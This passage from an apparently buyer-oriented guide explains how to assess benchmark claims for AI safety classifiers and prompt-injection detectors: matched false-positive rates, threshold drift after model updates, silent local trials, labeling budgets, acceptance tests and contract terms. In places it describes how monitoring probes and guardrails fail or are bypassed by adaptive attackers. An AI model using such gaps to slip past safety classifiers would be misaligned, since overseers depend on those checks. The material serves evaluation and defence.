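On BIPIA, resetting the threshold turns a 7.8-point deficit into a 3.9-point lead. But the dataset has only 125 prompts, and Goehausen and Sousa used the same prompts to choose the threshold and measure the score. Their global threshold was meant to avoid this kind of tuning for each dataset. On Deepset, they compare the reset result with Vigil, an open-source tool that scored 61.5%, rather than with the leading rival, which scored 88.0%. The resulting 30-point lead doesn't measure performance against the stronger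 product.

Ten other datasets that could have had a second line don't have one. Some contain only attacks, and some rivals never published a false-positive rate. A reader can't tell how many of the ten lines are missing because matching the false-positive rates would have made Gate AI look worse.

The selection rule doesn't apply to the Lakera column. On Deepset, matching Lakera's false-positive rate lowered Gate AI's F1 from 90.8% to 88.7%, and Goehausen and Sousa published the lower score. Readers can discover the problem only because they also state the full rule below the table.

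### From the report to the advertisement

Constellation Network's marketing article has fewer caveats than the technical report, which is dated a day later. The article introduces all seven Lakera comparisons as matched, though it explains the exceptions further down. It gives Gate AI's false-positive rates as 2.06% on NotInject and 1.03% on the WildGuard set, or 7 and 10 false flags. The technical report's figures imply 9 and 14.

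A Constellation Network employee called Gate AI "#1 across 16 public benchmarks" in a launch post on Product Hunt, a site where companies announce new products. The technical report ranks it first on 8 of 15 benchmarks and as low as seventh on one. The employee also claimed that Gate AI beat the leading enterprise vendor "96.6% to 83.7% F1 head-to-head".

The 83.7% equals the plain average of Lakera's seven scores in the technical report, two of which aren't F1 scores. The same average for Gate AI is 95.1%, not 96.6%. When a reader asked who had run the benchmarks, the company said its own team had and pointed to the published method.

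### An order for the checks

A reader can repeat these checks on any vendor's comparison. The first four need only the published results, so they come before tracing sources, which takes longer.

1. **Find the rows behind the headline.** Write down the detection rate and false-positive rate of each product at the exact setting used in the claim. Multiply the false-positive rate by the number of harmless items to get a count, and use the rounding to find the highest count a rate of "0.0%" allows.
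2. **Calculate any missing false-positive rate.** It equals detection rate × (1 − precision) / precision × (harmful items / harmless items). If the report doesn't give the mix of items, the accuracy can supply it, as in the GenTel example.
3. **Compare the operating points.** If one product catches more harm and flags fewer harmless items, it wins on that test without any matching. Otherwise, look for a published setting at which the rates agree. If there isn't one, apply the break-even rule with your own prevalence and costs.
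4. **Look at the subgroups.** Check the false-positive rate in your own language and industry, and find out which kinds of attack produce the lead. Small tables may also contain a closer match than the headline does.
5. **Trace each rival's score.** Find out who ran the rival's product, when, on which items and at which setting. A score copied from an older paper describes an older product.
6. **Check training and threshold selection.** Find out whether the vendor trained its product on the test datasets, and whether it chose the threshold on the items it then scored. Look for a result on a dataset that the vendor left out of training.
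7. **Read the notes on missing results.** Look for rules that decide which rivals, datasets or matched scores appear. A rule that depends on whether the vendor's score goes up makes the published set unrepresentative.
8. **Compare the sales claim with the technical report.** Check that percentages correspond to whole numbers of items, that averages don't combine different measures, and that words such as "matched" still apply to every row.

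A comparison can fail a check without favoring the vendor. The GenTel mismatch made Gate AI's task harder, and NeuralTrust's English results support a substantial lead even though its headline comparison isn't matched. It helps to record which side each problem favors and, where possible, by how many percentage points.

### What to ask the two vendors

Besides the general disclosures, a buyer should ask NeuralTrust for its detection rate at the threshold that flags no more harmless prompts than Bedrock did. The company already has the scores, so this requires no new test. If tied scores leave no such threshold, NeuralTrust should say so. The buyer should also ask for Bedrock's exact number of false flags, since matching zero and matching five lead to different thresholds.

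NeuralTrust's 10,800 jailbreaks divide evenly into 30 for each combination of attack family, language and industry. The buyer should therefore ask whether the prompts in the nine languages are translations of the same originals, because translations wouldn't count as independent evidence.

Constellation Network should provide every matched comparison, including those its selection rule removed, using a version of Gate AI trained without the dataset used in that comparison. It should also run the current version of Lakera Guard on the same prompts, at a setting the buyer would use. Each product's detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1% or below, on attacks that both claim to cover, would be more useful than the match at 29.5%.

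With their proposed deployment thresholds fixed in advance, both vendors could then run their classifiers on a sample of the buyer's own harmless traffic and return a score for every item.

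## Whether benchmark results hold after deployment

A sound matched comparison measures how specific versions of the classifiers performed on one set of items, and results may differ on a buyer's own service. A threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless items in the test may flag 10% of those on the service. The detection rate may fall because users ask for other kinds of harm or word their requests differently. If it falls more for one classifier than another, the ranking may change. Fixed test sets also don't measure how well a classifier resists people who adapt to it.

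### When the model under a probe changes

A probe reads the main model's activations, so replacing the main model changes the probe's input even if users keep sending the same prompts. Shire and Kim measured the effect of 16 public model updates. For each update, they trained a probe on the old model's activations, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and froze both. They then compared the probe's flags on the same prompts under the old and new models. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset, which made 18 cases. In each case they trained five probes and averaged the results over 1,000 random divisions of the harmless prompts.

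The first phase had nine cases, mostly updates from a base model, which only continues text, to a version trained to follow instructions. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of them. The second phase had nine more, mostly updates from one instruction-following version to another. The rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. Ordinary version updates may therefore change the rate less, but prompt formatting also differed between the phases, and Shire and Kim don't attribute the difference in results to the kind of update.

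The table gives six of the 18 cases.

| Update | New false-positive rate as a multiple of the old | Detection, old and new | AUC, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1%, 42.7% | 0.909, 0.913 |
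| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73.2%, 74.1% | 0.978, 0.977 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, the largest rise in the study. (The multiple is 17.4 instead of 15 because it averages the ratios from the separate divisions.) On the service with a million requests a day, daily false alarms would rise from about 10,000 to about 151,000. Detection also rose, as it did in all ten cases where the false-positive rate doubled.

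The last row is worse for safety because the probe's detection rate fell by half, even though it almost stopped raising false alarms. A team that judged the update by user complaints would think the probe had improved. This was the only such case among the 18, so a buyer can't use it to estimate how often to expect one.

The false-positive rate can also change by a different amount on hard harmless items than on the rest. After the Phi update, the rate on the main dataset was only 1.2 times the old one, but the probe flagged XSTest's safe prompts 2.2 times as often. Setting thresholds for a looser target of 5% made large changes less common, but the false-positive rate still at least doubled in five of the 18 cases and fell by more than half in one.

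Customers who fine-tune their own models can also push a probe's false-positive rate above its target. Shire and Kim fine-tuned a Mistral model on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times the target with Alpaca and 21 times with PKU-SafeRLHF. Each result comes from one training run, but it suggests that making a model safer can raise the false-positive rate of the probe monitoring it.

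All these results concern probes on open models with at most 9 billion parameters. A separate classifier that reads only text gives a prompt the same score whichever main model is running. But a new main model may write different responses, which changes the text an output filter scores, and the vendor may also update the classifier.

### Why AUC misses the change

AUC changed by at most 0.0058 in the 18 cases. An update that adds the same amount to every score doesn't change AUC, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. But with the threshold fixed, more harmful and harmless items now reach it.

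Suppose harmless and harmful scores follow bell curves with means of 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless items and 37% of harmful ones. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, the same threshold flags about 15% of harmless items and 83% of harmful ones, while the AUC stays at 0.92. These figures are close to those in the table's first row.

Real updates also change the spread of the scores. The shift in the average score on harmless inputs accounted for the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 73% of the 63 measurements from the second phase. Including the change in spread raised this to 90.5%.

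A team that checks a probe by recalculating its AUC after an update can miss large changes in its false-positive rate. Shire and Kim tried a rule that raises an alarm if AUC drops by 0.05 or falls below 0.70. They applied it to probes at every layer they had measured in the first phase, 156 in all. The rule caught 1.9% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved. Comparing how many stored harmless prompts the probe flagged before and after the update caught 93.6% of those cases and correctly cleared 88.6% of the rest.

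### Resetting the threshold

The same stored prompts can be used to restore the false-positive rate. The team runs them through the updated model, sorts the new scores, and moves the threshold until it again flags 1% of them. This needs no new labels because the team already knows the prompts are harmless. With 1,000 stored prompts, resetting the threshold brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine first-phase cases.

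Resetting the threshold doesn't necessarily restore the old detection rate. Before the Mistral update in the first row, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts. After the update, it caught 79.1% at the old threshold but only 35.1% after the reset. All of the apparent gain had come from flagging more prompts of every kind. Detection also fell on the second dataset, from 71.3% before the update to 62.6% after the reset. In the other seven cases, detection after the reset stayed close to the old rate or rose.

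The stored prompts used to reset the threshold must resemble the probe's current traffic. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study in which resetting a threshold on prompts from a different population left the false-positive rate off target. The team also needs the prompts themselves because their old scores can't be used to set a threshold for the new model. A reset on a small sample needs the same safety margin as the original threshold.

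### When the inputs change

Customers have to choose a threshold before they see the traffic it will apply to. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) acknowledges this as a limitation of its own test of prompt-injection detectors.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then used the same thresholds on ToxicChat and WildChat, which contain prompts from real chatbot users. Across four main models, a detector called MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless ToxicChat prompts. On WildChat, the rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of five detectors and four models.

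Some of this is chance, because each threshold came from only 200 Dolly prompts. With so few, chance alone could plausibly produce an actual false-positive rate of up to about 9%, but most of the results were higher. MTK also did better with thresholds from equally small samples of ToxicChat, so the kind of prompt mattered as well as the number. MTK and the linear probe had also used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, which probably put them at a further disadvantage by making them rate Dolly prompts as unusually safe.

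The table shows what happened to four detectors that read the internals of Llama-2. Detection rates are averages over 12 families of jailbreaks.

| Detector | ToxicChat prompts flagged, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |

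MTK comes first and leads GradSafe by 19 points when thresholds are set on Dolly, but it comes third and trails GradSafe by almost 13 points when they are set on real users' prompts. The Dolly thresholds matched the detectors' false-positive rates on Dolly, but with those thresholds MTK flagged three times as many harmless ToxicChat prompts as GradSafe. Tehabsim and colleagues warn against treating their cross-detector results as a ranking, partly because they had to adapt some of the detectors. The results are still useful to a buyer because they show that the order depended on which harmless prompts were used to set the thresholds, as it did in Karne's test.

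Averages over attack families can hide how sensitive detection is to a small threshold error. One family adds an adversarial string of text to each request. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at a false-positive rate of 7.6%.

False-positive rates don't always drift from their targets on real data. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), which presents a dataset from a contest in attacking an email assistant, tests four defenses with thresholds aimed at a 5% false-positive rate. On 1,000 real workplace emails from the Enron collection, the defenses flagged 0%, 4.0%, 5.0% and 5.7%, so three of the four stayed close to the target. The fourth raised no false alarms, and a lower threshold might have let it catch more attacks.

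A classifier's detection rate can fall sharply even when its false-positive rate barely changes. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of a curated set of violations while blocking 9% of harmless items. On prompt injections aimed at AI agents, it caught 54% while blocking 10% of harmless items. It was competitive with the other classifiers on the curated set, but some of them clearly beat it on the injections. Meta built Llama Guard 3 to recognize harmful content, and a prompt injection may contain none if, for example, it only tells the agent to forward someone's files.

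*UNIGUARD*, by Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), reports larger reversals. PolicyGuard-4B, a classifier trained to spot violations of written policies, had an F1 of 87.6% on a benchmark for that task but only 7.1% on records of AI agents using tools. AgentDoG-4B, trained on such records, scored 60.6% on the policy benchmark and 71.1% on the agent records. Both classifiers ran at default settings, so different operating points may explain part of the gap. Still, comparing them at matched false-positive rates on the policy benchmark would have revealed little about how they perform on the agent records.

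Pham and colleagues also tested a confidence threshold, below which the classifier passes a case to a reviewer instead of deciding it alone. They set the threshold so that the classifier decided at least 80% of cases in the development data. On three unseen benchmarks, it decided only 34% to 42% of cases without special training to make its confidence more accurate, and 73% to 78% with that training. A company that had hired enough reviewers for 20% of its cases would have had about three times as many to review as planned without the training, and slightly more than planned with it.

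Results can also change with language. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes tests for refugee services in which guardrails gave different scores when the same policy was written in English and in Farsi. A buyer therefore has to test the classifier in every language it will receive, in the policy text as well as in users' messages.

### Running a local trial

The most direct way to find out whether a benchmark result holds is to run the leading candidates silently on the service's own traffic, as Anthropic did with its replacement classifier. For a comparison of products, the steps are:

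1. Send the same requests to every candidate and store the scores. Include requests that the current filter blocks, since leaving them out would remove much of the harm.
2. Sort the requests by which candidates flagged them, at the thresholds taken from the benchmark or the vendor.
3. Draw a random sample from each group, including the requests that no candidate flagged. Have reviewers label the samples under the buyer's policy without seeing any scores.
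4. Multiply the harmful share of each sample by the size of its group. This weights the sample back to the traffic.
5. Reset each threshold to the chosen false-positive rate, using harmless requests from this first period.
6. Freeze the new thresholds and repeat the sampling on traffic from a later period. Compare detection there.

Suppose the example service runs candidates A and B for one day, each at the threshold where it flagged 1% of harmless items on a benchmark. The buyer labels 6,500 of the day's million requests.

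| Group | Requests | Labeled | Harmful in the sample | Estimated harmful in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 4,000 | 500 | 75 | 600 |
| Only A flags | 6,000 | 500 | 5 | 60 |
| Only B flags | 16,000 | 500 | 5 | 160 |
| Neither flags | 974,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 195 |

The weighting matters because flagged requests make up a far larger share of the sample than of the traffic. About 1.3% of the labeled requests are harmful, but the weighted rate is about 0.1% (1,015 in a million).

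A flagged 10,000 requests, of which about 660 were harmful, and had a false-positive rate of 0.93%. B flagged 20,000, of which about 760 were harmful, and had a rate of 1.93%. Only B's threshold has drifted. B catches about 100 more harmful requests but raises 9,900 more false alarms, so the buyer can't yet tell which is better. The next step is to raise B's threshold until its false-positive rate matches A's, then compare them on another day.

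The samples are also too small to show which candidate catches more harmful requests. Five harmful requests among 500 are compatible with a true share between about 0.3% and 2.3%, so the group that only B flagged could contain between 50 and 370 harmful requests. Most of the next labels should go to requests on which the candidates disagree, since only those affect which one catches more.

A silent trial blocks no one, so it can't measure how people would react to being blocked. Some would give up and others would reword their requests, so the chosen classifier would see different traffic once it started blocking.

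### Why misses take so many labels

The requests that neither candidate flagged matter when a buyer wants to know how much harm a classifier lets through. In the example, the reviewers labeled 5,000 of these requests and found one that was harmful, which scales up to 195 in the whole group. Because of sampling error, the true number could be anywhere from about 5 to 1,085. A's detection rate could then be anywhere from 35% to 80%, even if the estimates for the other groups were exact.

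Estimating the number of false alarms takes much less labeling, because the buyer can look for them among flagged requests, where they are common. Labeling 100 of the 10,000 requests that A flagged would give that number to within about 5%.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), a study of how platforms could report error rates under European law, gives the number of random labels needed to estimate a rare share. To be within 20% of the true value with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

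n = 96 × (1 − p) / p

labels, where p is the harmful share of the unflagged requests.

| Harmful share of unflagged requests | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 865 |
| 1% | 9,508 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 |

Classifier A missed an estimated 355 requests among the 990,000 it didn't flag, or 0.036%. Estimating that share to within 20% would take about 268,000 labels. The study's annotator judged around 600 online comments an hour. At that speed, the labeling would take about 450 hours, and requests about chemistry or malware would take longer to label. A better classifier would require even more labels because it leaves fewer misses to find.

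Stratified sampling reduces the number of unflagged requests that people need to label. The tester uses a separate model to score the unflagged requests, divides them into bins by score, and labels a random sample from each bin. The tester then estimates the harmful share of all unflagged requests by averaging the bins' harmful shares, weighted by the number of requests in each bin. A poor scoring model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people decide which requests are harmful.

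The study recommends about eight bins of equal size. The tester first labels about 50 items in each, then puts most of the remaining effort into bins where harmful and harmless items are mixed. On a collection of news comments, 4.1% of which were toxic after filtering, this cut the labels needed from 2,247 to about 940. In samples from six Reddit forums, the estimated saving was between 15% and 42%. Even halving the labels needed in the example would leave 134,000. When harm is that rare, the first 50 items labeled in most bins will include no harmful ones, so they give little guidance on where to look next.

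For most buyers, the practical compromise is to measure the false-positive rate and set the threshold on local traffic, then measure the detection rate at that threshold on a labeled set of harmful items. The result is more relevant than one at the benchmark's own operating point, but it still depends on how closely the harmful items resemble what the service will receive.

### Monitoring after purchase

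The buyer needs to recheck the threshold whenever the vendor updates the classifier, the buyer replaces a model that a probe reads, or the service adds a language or a new group of users. Hosted classifiers can change without any action by the buyer, so the contract should specify whether the vendor must announce updates.

After an update, the buyer can rescore a stored set of harmless requests and count the flags. The lower the target false-positive rate, the larger this set has to be. At a 1% rate, a set of 1,000 should produce about ten flags, and a jump to 20 would be noticeable. With a set of 100, the same doubling would be from one flag to two, which could easily be chance. The buyer should also rescore a stored set of labeled harmful items, because harmless requests can't show a loss of detection like the one after the second Mistral update. Both sets need fresh requests from time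 to time, or the threshold will be fitted to outdated traffic.

Between updates, the simplest check is to track the share of traffic the classifier flags. When harm is rare, nearly all flags at a 1% threshold are false, so this share is close to the false-positive rate. In the example, A flags 1.00% of all requests and has a false-positive rate of 0.93%. This estimate is not useful at a target of 0.05%, because true detections could outnumber false alarms.

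The flag rate also can't show an increase in harmful requests that the classifier lets through, as Sandoval and Topcu (2026) point out in *Regime-Conditional Verification*. These requests look like ordinary passed traffic and don't change the number of blocks.

Another option is to compare the whole distribution of recent scores with an earlier one. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor that does this over the latest 100 or 200 scores. It caught 86.8% of the changes Leong introduced, but most of those replaced harmless traffic with mostly harmful prompts, which is much easier to notice than a few extra harmful requests in a million. An alarm means only that the scores have changed, so the classifier may still be just as accurate. False alarms also became 5.4 times as common on varied production traffic until Leong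 recalibrated the monitor on representative requests.

Shire and Kim found a similar weakness when they used a statistical test of this kind after model updates. The test detected 96.6% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, but it also raised an alarm in almost half of the other cases. Counting flags on the stored prompts detected nearly as many of these changes and raised far fewer alarms in the other cases.

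Sandoval and Topcu train small probes on a classifier's internal state to estimate whether each verdict agrees with the deployer's policy. If the estimates get worse, an alarm tells people to label fresh cases and retrain the probes. The probes can overrule the classifier, which is fine-tuned only as a last resort. In 79 of 100 simulated episodes in which a new category of harm entered the traffic, retraining the probes restored performance within the labeling budget.

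In a separate test of the alarm, the new category typically made up 11.5% of traffic by the time the alarm went off. On the example service, that would be 115,000 requests a day. The service normally receives only about 1,000 harmful requests a day, though some of the 115,000 would be harmless because each new category mixed harmful and harmless items. The method could catch a large campaign, but a handful of dangerous requests would pass unnoticed. It also requires access to the classifier's internals, so it can't be used with most hosted products.

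Retraining on recent traffic can help with gradual change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) compares a jailbreak detector trained on one month of data with one retrained every week. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector trained once caught 98.0% of jailbreaks (±2 points), and the weekly one caught 99.8%. The weekly detector did equally well when it learned from its own labels instead of human ones. Each retraining changes the classifier's scores, so the threshold has to be reset every time.

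## What benchmark evidence can support in a high-stakes purchase

Suppose a matched comparison shows that classifier X detects more than classifier Y. To get from that result to a decision to buy X, a buyer needs five more premises:

1. The harms in the test are the ones the buyer wants to stop.
2. The buyer can run X at the false-positive rate used in the test.
3. The result holds on the buyer's own traffic.
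4. X's extra detection reduces the harm that gets through the whole system, including the main model and any reviewers.
5. The harm that X still misses is tolerable.

If only the last premise fails, X is the better product but still isn't good enough. A ranking can't establish that premise, however well the tester matched the thresholds.

### Whether X is better for this buyer

A buyer can check the first two premises from a detailed report. Iris Content Guard led Reflection's test overall but trailed on chemical weapons, so a buyer worried about nerve agents should look first at the chemical-weapons results. For clinical tools, child safety and other high-stakes uses, Artificial Analysis similarly advises giving more weight to detection of the harms specific to the field than to overall F1. The false-positive rate can also rule out a result. NeuralTrust's 18-point lead over Amazon, for example,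 is no use to a service that can't accept a rate of 2.3%.

Checking the third premise requires data from the buyer's service, and a silent local trial is the best way to get it. Until the buyer has that data, they should treat a narrow lead as a tie, because changing the harmless prompts used to set the thresholds has reversed larger leads.

The fourth premise is easy to overlook because most tests run the classifier alone. In a real system, the main model also refuses many harmful requests, and catching those again adds little. If a tester sends 1,000 harmful requests and the main model refuses 900, the classifier's added benefit depends mostly on how many of the other 100 it catches.

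| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Caught among the 900 the model refuses | 870 | 810 |
| Caught among the 100 the model answers | 30 | 50 |
| Caught in total | 900 | 860 |
| Harmful answers that reach the user | 70 | 50 |

Classifier X scores four percentage points higher than classifier Y on the benchmark, but a system with Y gives fewer harmful answers. The requests a classifier catches can overlap heavily with those the main model already refuses. In Karne's test, even the best text classifier missed almost half of the softly worded requests that the chat model had answered. A buyer should therefore ask for the detection rate on requests that its own main model answers.

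The value of extra detection also depends on how many times someone can try. If X misses 5% of harmful requests, Y misses 10% and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − miss rate)^k. Over three attempts, that is 14% for X and 27% for Y. Over 50 attempts, it is 92% for X and more than 99% for Y, so X's advantage nearly disappears. A service that suspends accounts after three flags keeps most of the benefit of the better classifier, at least until attackers open new accounts. Real attackers also learn from each block, so their later attempts are likely to succeed more often than this formula predicts.

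### How large a miss rate a clean result allows

The rule of three applies to misses as well as false alarms. If X catches all 300 independent harmful items in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is still about 1%, since 0.99^300 is about 0.049. One miss raises the limit to 1.6%, and three misses raise it to 2.6%.

Whether a 1% miss rate is tolerable depends on how many serious attempts the service receives. At 50 attempts a year, it gives a 39% chance of at least one miss a year. A 0.1% miss rate would cut that to about 5%, but showing a rate that low requires testing 2,995 independent items without a miss.

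Benchmarks usually contain few items on severe harms. If a test of 1,000 harmful requests includes 20 about nerve agents and a classifier catches all 20, its miss rate on nerve agents could still be as high as 14%. The other 980 requests narrow that range only if the classifier's performance on fraud or hate speech predicts its performance on nerve agents, and results by category give little reason to assume it does.

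### The case for buying on a ranking, and the case against

Comparing classifiers at matched false-positive rates gives buyers better evidence than most of the alternatives. In a demonstration, the vendor usually picks the prompts. In a table of F1 scores, a loose threshold can give a product an advantage that a matched comparison removes. If the service is already running without a filter, waiting for perfect evidence leaves it unfiltered for longer.

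A ranking is almost enough for some buyers. If a company has already decided to run a classifier and the candidates cost about the same, it only needs to know which one is best. In that case, a product that misses 40% of harmful requests is a better purchase than one that misses 50%, even though both perform poorly.

One argument against relying on a ranking is that it always produces a winner, which a buyer can mistake for a safe product. Iris came first in Reflection's test but still missed 317 of 1,479 harmful requests at the 5% false-positive limit. If a company opens a more dangerous service or relaxes its other controls because it has bought the top-ranked classifier, it could end up worse off than if it had bought nothing.

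Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* reports that the company has yet to see, in its customer work, a guardrail that attackers can't bypass when they adapt their methods. It adds that several customers found a significant gap between a vendor's claimed detection rate and the rate against realistic attackers. Mindgard has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells security testing, and it gives no figures to show how large the gap usually is. A benchmark with a fixed list of prompts can't measure the gap either, because the prompts don't change in response to the guardrail.

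Much of the disagreement depends on which decision the buyer is making. If the service will run anyway, the buyer needs to know which classifier performs better than the others. The case against relying on benchmarks is stronger when the buyer is deciding whether the service is safe enough to run, which requires an absolute measure of performance.

### Four uses, from excluding products to justifying deployment

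A matched comparison is more useful for ruling out classifiers than for approving one. If a classifier misses many plainly worded harmful requests at a workable false-positive rate, an attacker needs no skill to get past it. Even a classifier that catches them all may miss a disguised request.

| Use of the comparison | How well it supports the decision | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding a product | Well, if it trails by a wide margin on the buyer's harms | Confirmation that the tester used the right version, policy and settings |
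| Making a shortlist | Fairly well, if products within the margin of error stay on it | Price, speed, languages covered, and a threshold the buyer can adjust |
| Setting an acceptance test | Partly, by showing what pass mark is realistic | A tolerable miss rate, new harmful items, and harmless items from the buyer's traffic |
| Justifying deployment | Poorly on its own | A passed acceptance test, attacks by skilled testers on the whole system, and a plan for misses |

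Moderate evidence is enough to exclude a product, because a mistaken exclusion only removes one candidate. Deploying a product requires much stronger evidence, because a mistake could lead to the harm the buyer wanted to prevent. A vendor's own test can justify excluding its product if the product does badly, since the vendor had every reason to make it look good.

### One purchase, from shortlist to acceptance test

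Suppose a company's AI assistant for laboratory scientists receives 100,000 requests a day, nearly all of them harmless questions about chemistry and biology. The company wants a classifier to stop the assistant from helping with chemical and biological weapons. The system will hold each flagged request until a reviewer clears it. The reviewers can check 500 requests a day, so the company starts with a false-positive limit of 0.5%. The figures in this example are invented.

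The company expects 40 serious attempts a year and finds that its main model answers about 10% of such requests, so the classifier must catch about four a year. Management will accept at most one harmful answer in five years, or 0.2 a year. The highest acceptable miss rate on requests the model would answer is therefore 0.2 / 4, or 5%.

A company is making a shortlist from four products that an outside tester compared at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. On 400 requests about chemical and biological weapons, P caught 97%, Q 96%, R 92% and S 70%. The company confirms that the tester used S's recommended settings, then drops the product. P and Q differ by only four requests, so the company can conclude almost nothing from their order. It keeps both, and also keeps R because the ranking may be different on its own traffic.

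To compare the finalists, the company draws 10,000 requests from its own logs. Reviewers check the requests that any finalist flags and remove the few harmful ones. The company then sets each product's threshold to flag 38 of the harmless requests. Under Tong and colleagues' rule, this gives 95% confidence, for each product taken alone, that the true false-positive rate is below 0.5%.

Chemists and biologists write 300 new harmful requests, each based on a different scenario, and the company keeps only requests that its main model answers. P catches 270, Q 285 and R 264. Q catches 24 requests that P misses, and P catches 9 that Q misses. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.014 for this difference. Q is now the leading candidate, although P led the published comparison.

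A company that relied only on the ranking would buy Q, which ranked first, without checking whether it was good enough. Q missed 15 of 300, or exactly 5%. If that is its true miss rate, Q is at the limit of what the company can accept and would almost certainly fail a test designed to show that the rate is lower.

The company pays for more reviewers, who can check 1,000 requests a day, and raises its false-positive limit to 1%. It lowers Q's threshold until Q flags 60 of the 10,000 harmless requests. Q now misses 9 of the 300 harmful ones, or 3%.

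**Choosing the pass marks.** The acceptance test uses new items and has two conditions, both measured at the same frozen threshold:

- Q flags no more than 83 of 10,000 new harmless requests, which would show with 95% confidence that its false-positive rate is below 1%.
- Q misses no more than 38 of 1,000 new harmful requests, which would show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%.

To allow for chance, both marks are stricter than the limits. The threshold needs a margin too. If the company had set it to flag 83 requests in the first sample, Q would have failed the first condition about half the time. With the threshold set to flag 60, Q should fail only about 2% of the time.

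A smaller set of harmful requests would save work but be unfair to Q. With 300 requests, a classifier could miss at most eight and still pass, so one with a true miss rate of 3% would fail more than half the time. With 1,000, it would fail about 6% of the time. If each request takes a specialist 15 minutes to write and check, the larger set takes 250 hours, which the company needs to budget for before it signs anything.

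Q flags 66 harmless requests and misses 27 harmful ones, so it passes both conditions. The company can be 95% confident that Q's miss rate on requests like these is below about 3.7%. If the model would answer four harmful attempts a year without the classifier, a miss rate below that limit means at most one harmful answer about every seven years, on average.

The estimate of 40 attempts is now the least reliable number in that calculation. If the true number were 400, the same miss rate would allow about three harmful answers every two years. The acceptance test can't detect this error, so the company should check the estimate again once the classifier is running.

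The company also gives ten skilled testers a week each to get a prohibited answer from the whole system, adapting their approach as they go. If none succeeds, the result is encouraging, but at 95% confidence the true success rate among similarly skilled people given a week could still be as high as about a quarter. If one tester succeeds, the method matters more than the count, because others can copy it. The company should fix the weakness and test again before it opens the service.

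### Terms to put in the contract

An acceptance test protects the buyer only on the day of purchase. To stay protected afterward, the buyer has to negotiate rights before signing. In September 2026, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, issued a clause covering language models and products that depend on them. Private buyers can't rely on this clause, but it has some useful wording they can copy.

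The GSA clause lets the government run its own automated benchmarks on the system its users receive, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026). The contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools for this. Testing the deployed system matters because a separate demonstration copy may have a different threshold or policy.

Buyers need the vendor's explicit permission for adversarial testing. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) describes a review of seven leading AI developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection for outside testers. Their terms often prohibited such research, and companies sometimes suspended researchers who reported flaws. A buyer's hired testers could face the same terms. The contract should permit their work, protect their accounts, and state that it overrides the vendor's standard terms. The GSA clause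 takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

A right to test a classifier may not include a right to publish the results. The buyer should ask for both, with a short delay before publication so that the vendor can fix dangerous weaknesses.

Under the GSA clause, a contractor must report a material change that weakens safeguards or worsens performance within seven calendar days of identifying it, so the notice can arrive after the change has taken effect. A buyer of a safety classifier should ask for notice before any change to the model, threshold or policy, except urgent security fixes.

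Notice is useful only if the buyer has time to repeat the acceptance test. When a contractor replaces a model, the GSA clause requires it only to make "reasonable efforts" to provide access to the old and new versions together, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Zava also points out a gap for products built on another company's model. If that company retires the model, the contractor has five business days to pass on the notice and must make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. A buyer should ask which outside models a classifier depends on and when their developers plan to retire them.

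The contract should limit the false-positive rate on the buyer's own traffic. A promise of "a false-positive rate below 1%" is of little use if the vendor chooses the harmless items. The contract should require random sampling from the buyer's recent traffic, with items judged harmless or not under the buyer's policy. It should also set the sample size and how often the buyer will measure the rate.

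The parties need to agree on how to account for sampling error. If a classifier flags 83 or fewer requests in a sample of 10,000 harmless ones, they can conclude with 95% confidence that its false-positive rate is below 1%, and if it flags 118 or more, that the rate is above 1%. A count between 84 and 117 is inconclusive, so the contract could then require a second, larger sample.

The vendor could meet any false-positive limit by raising the threshold until the classifier flags almost nothing. The contract therefore also needs a minimum detection rate at the same threshold, measured on harmful items the buyer withheld from earlier tests.

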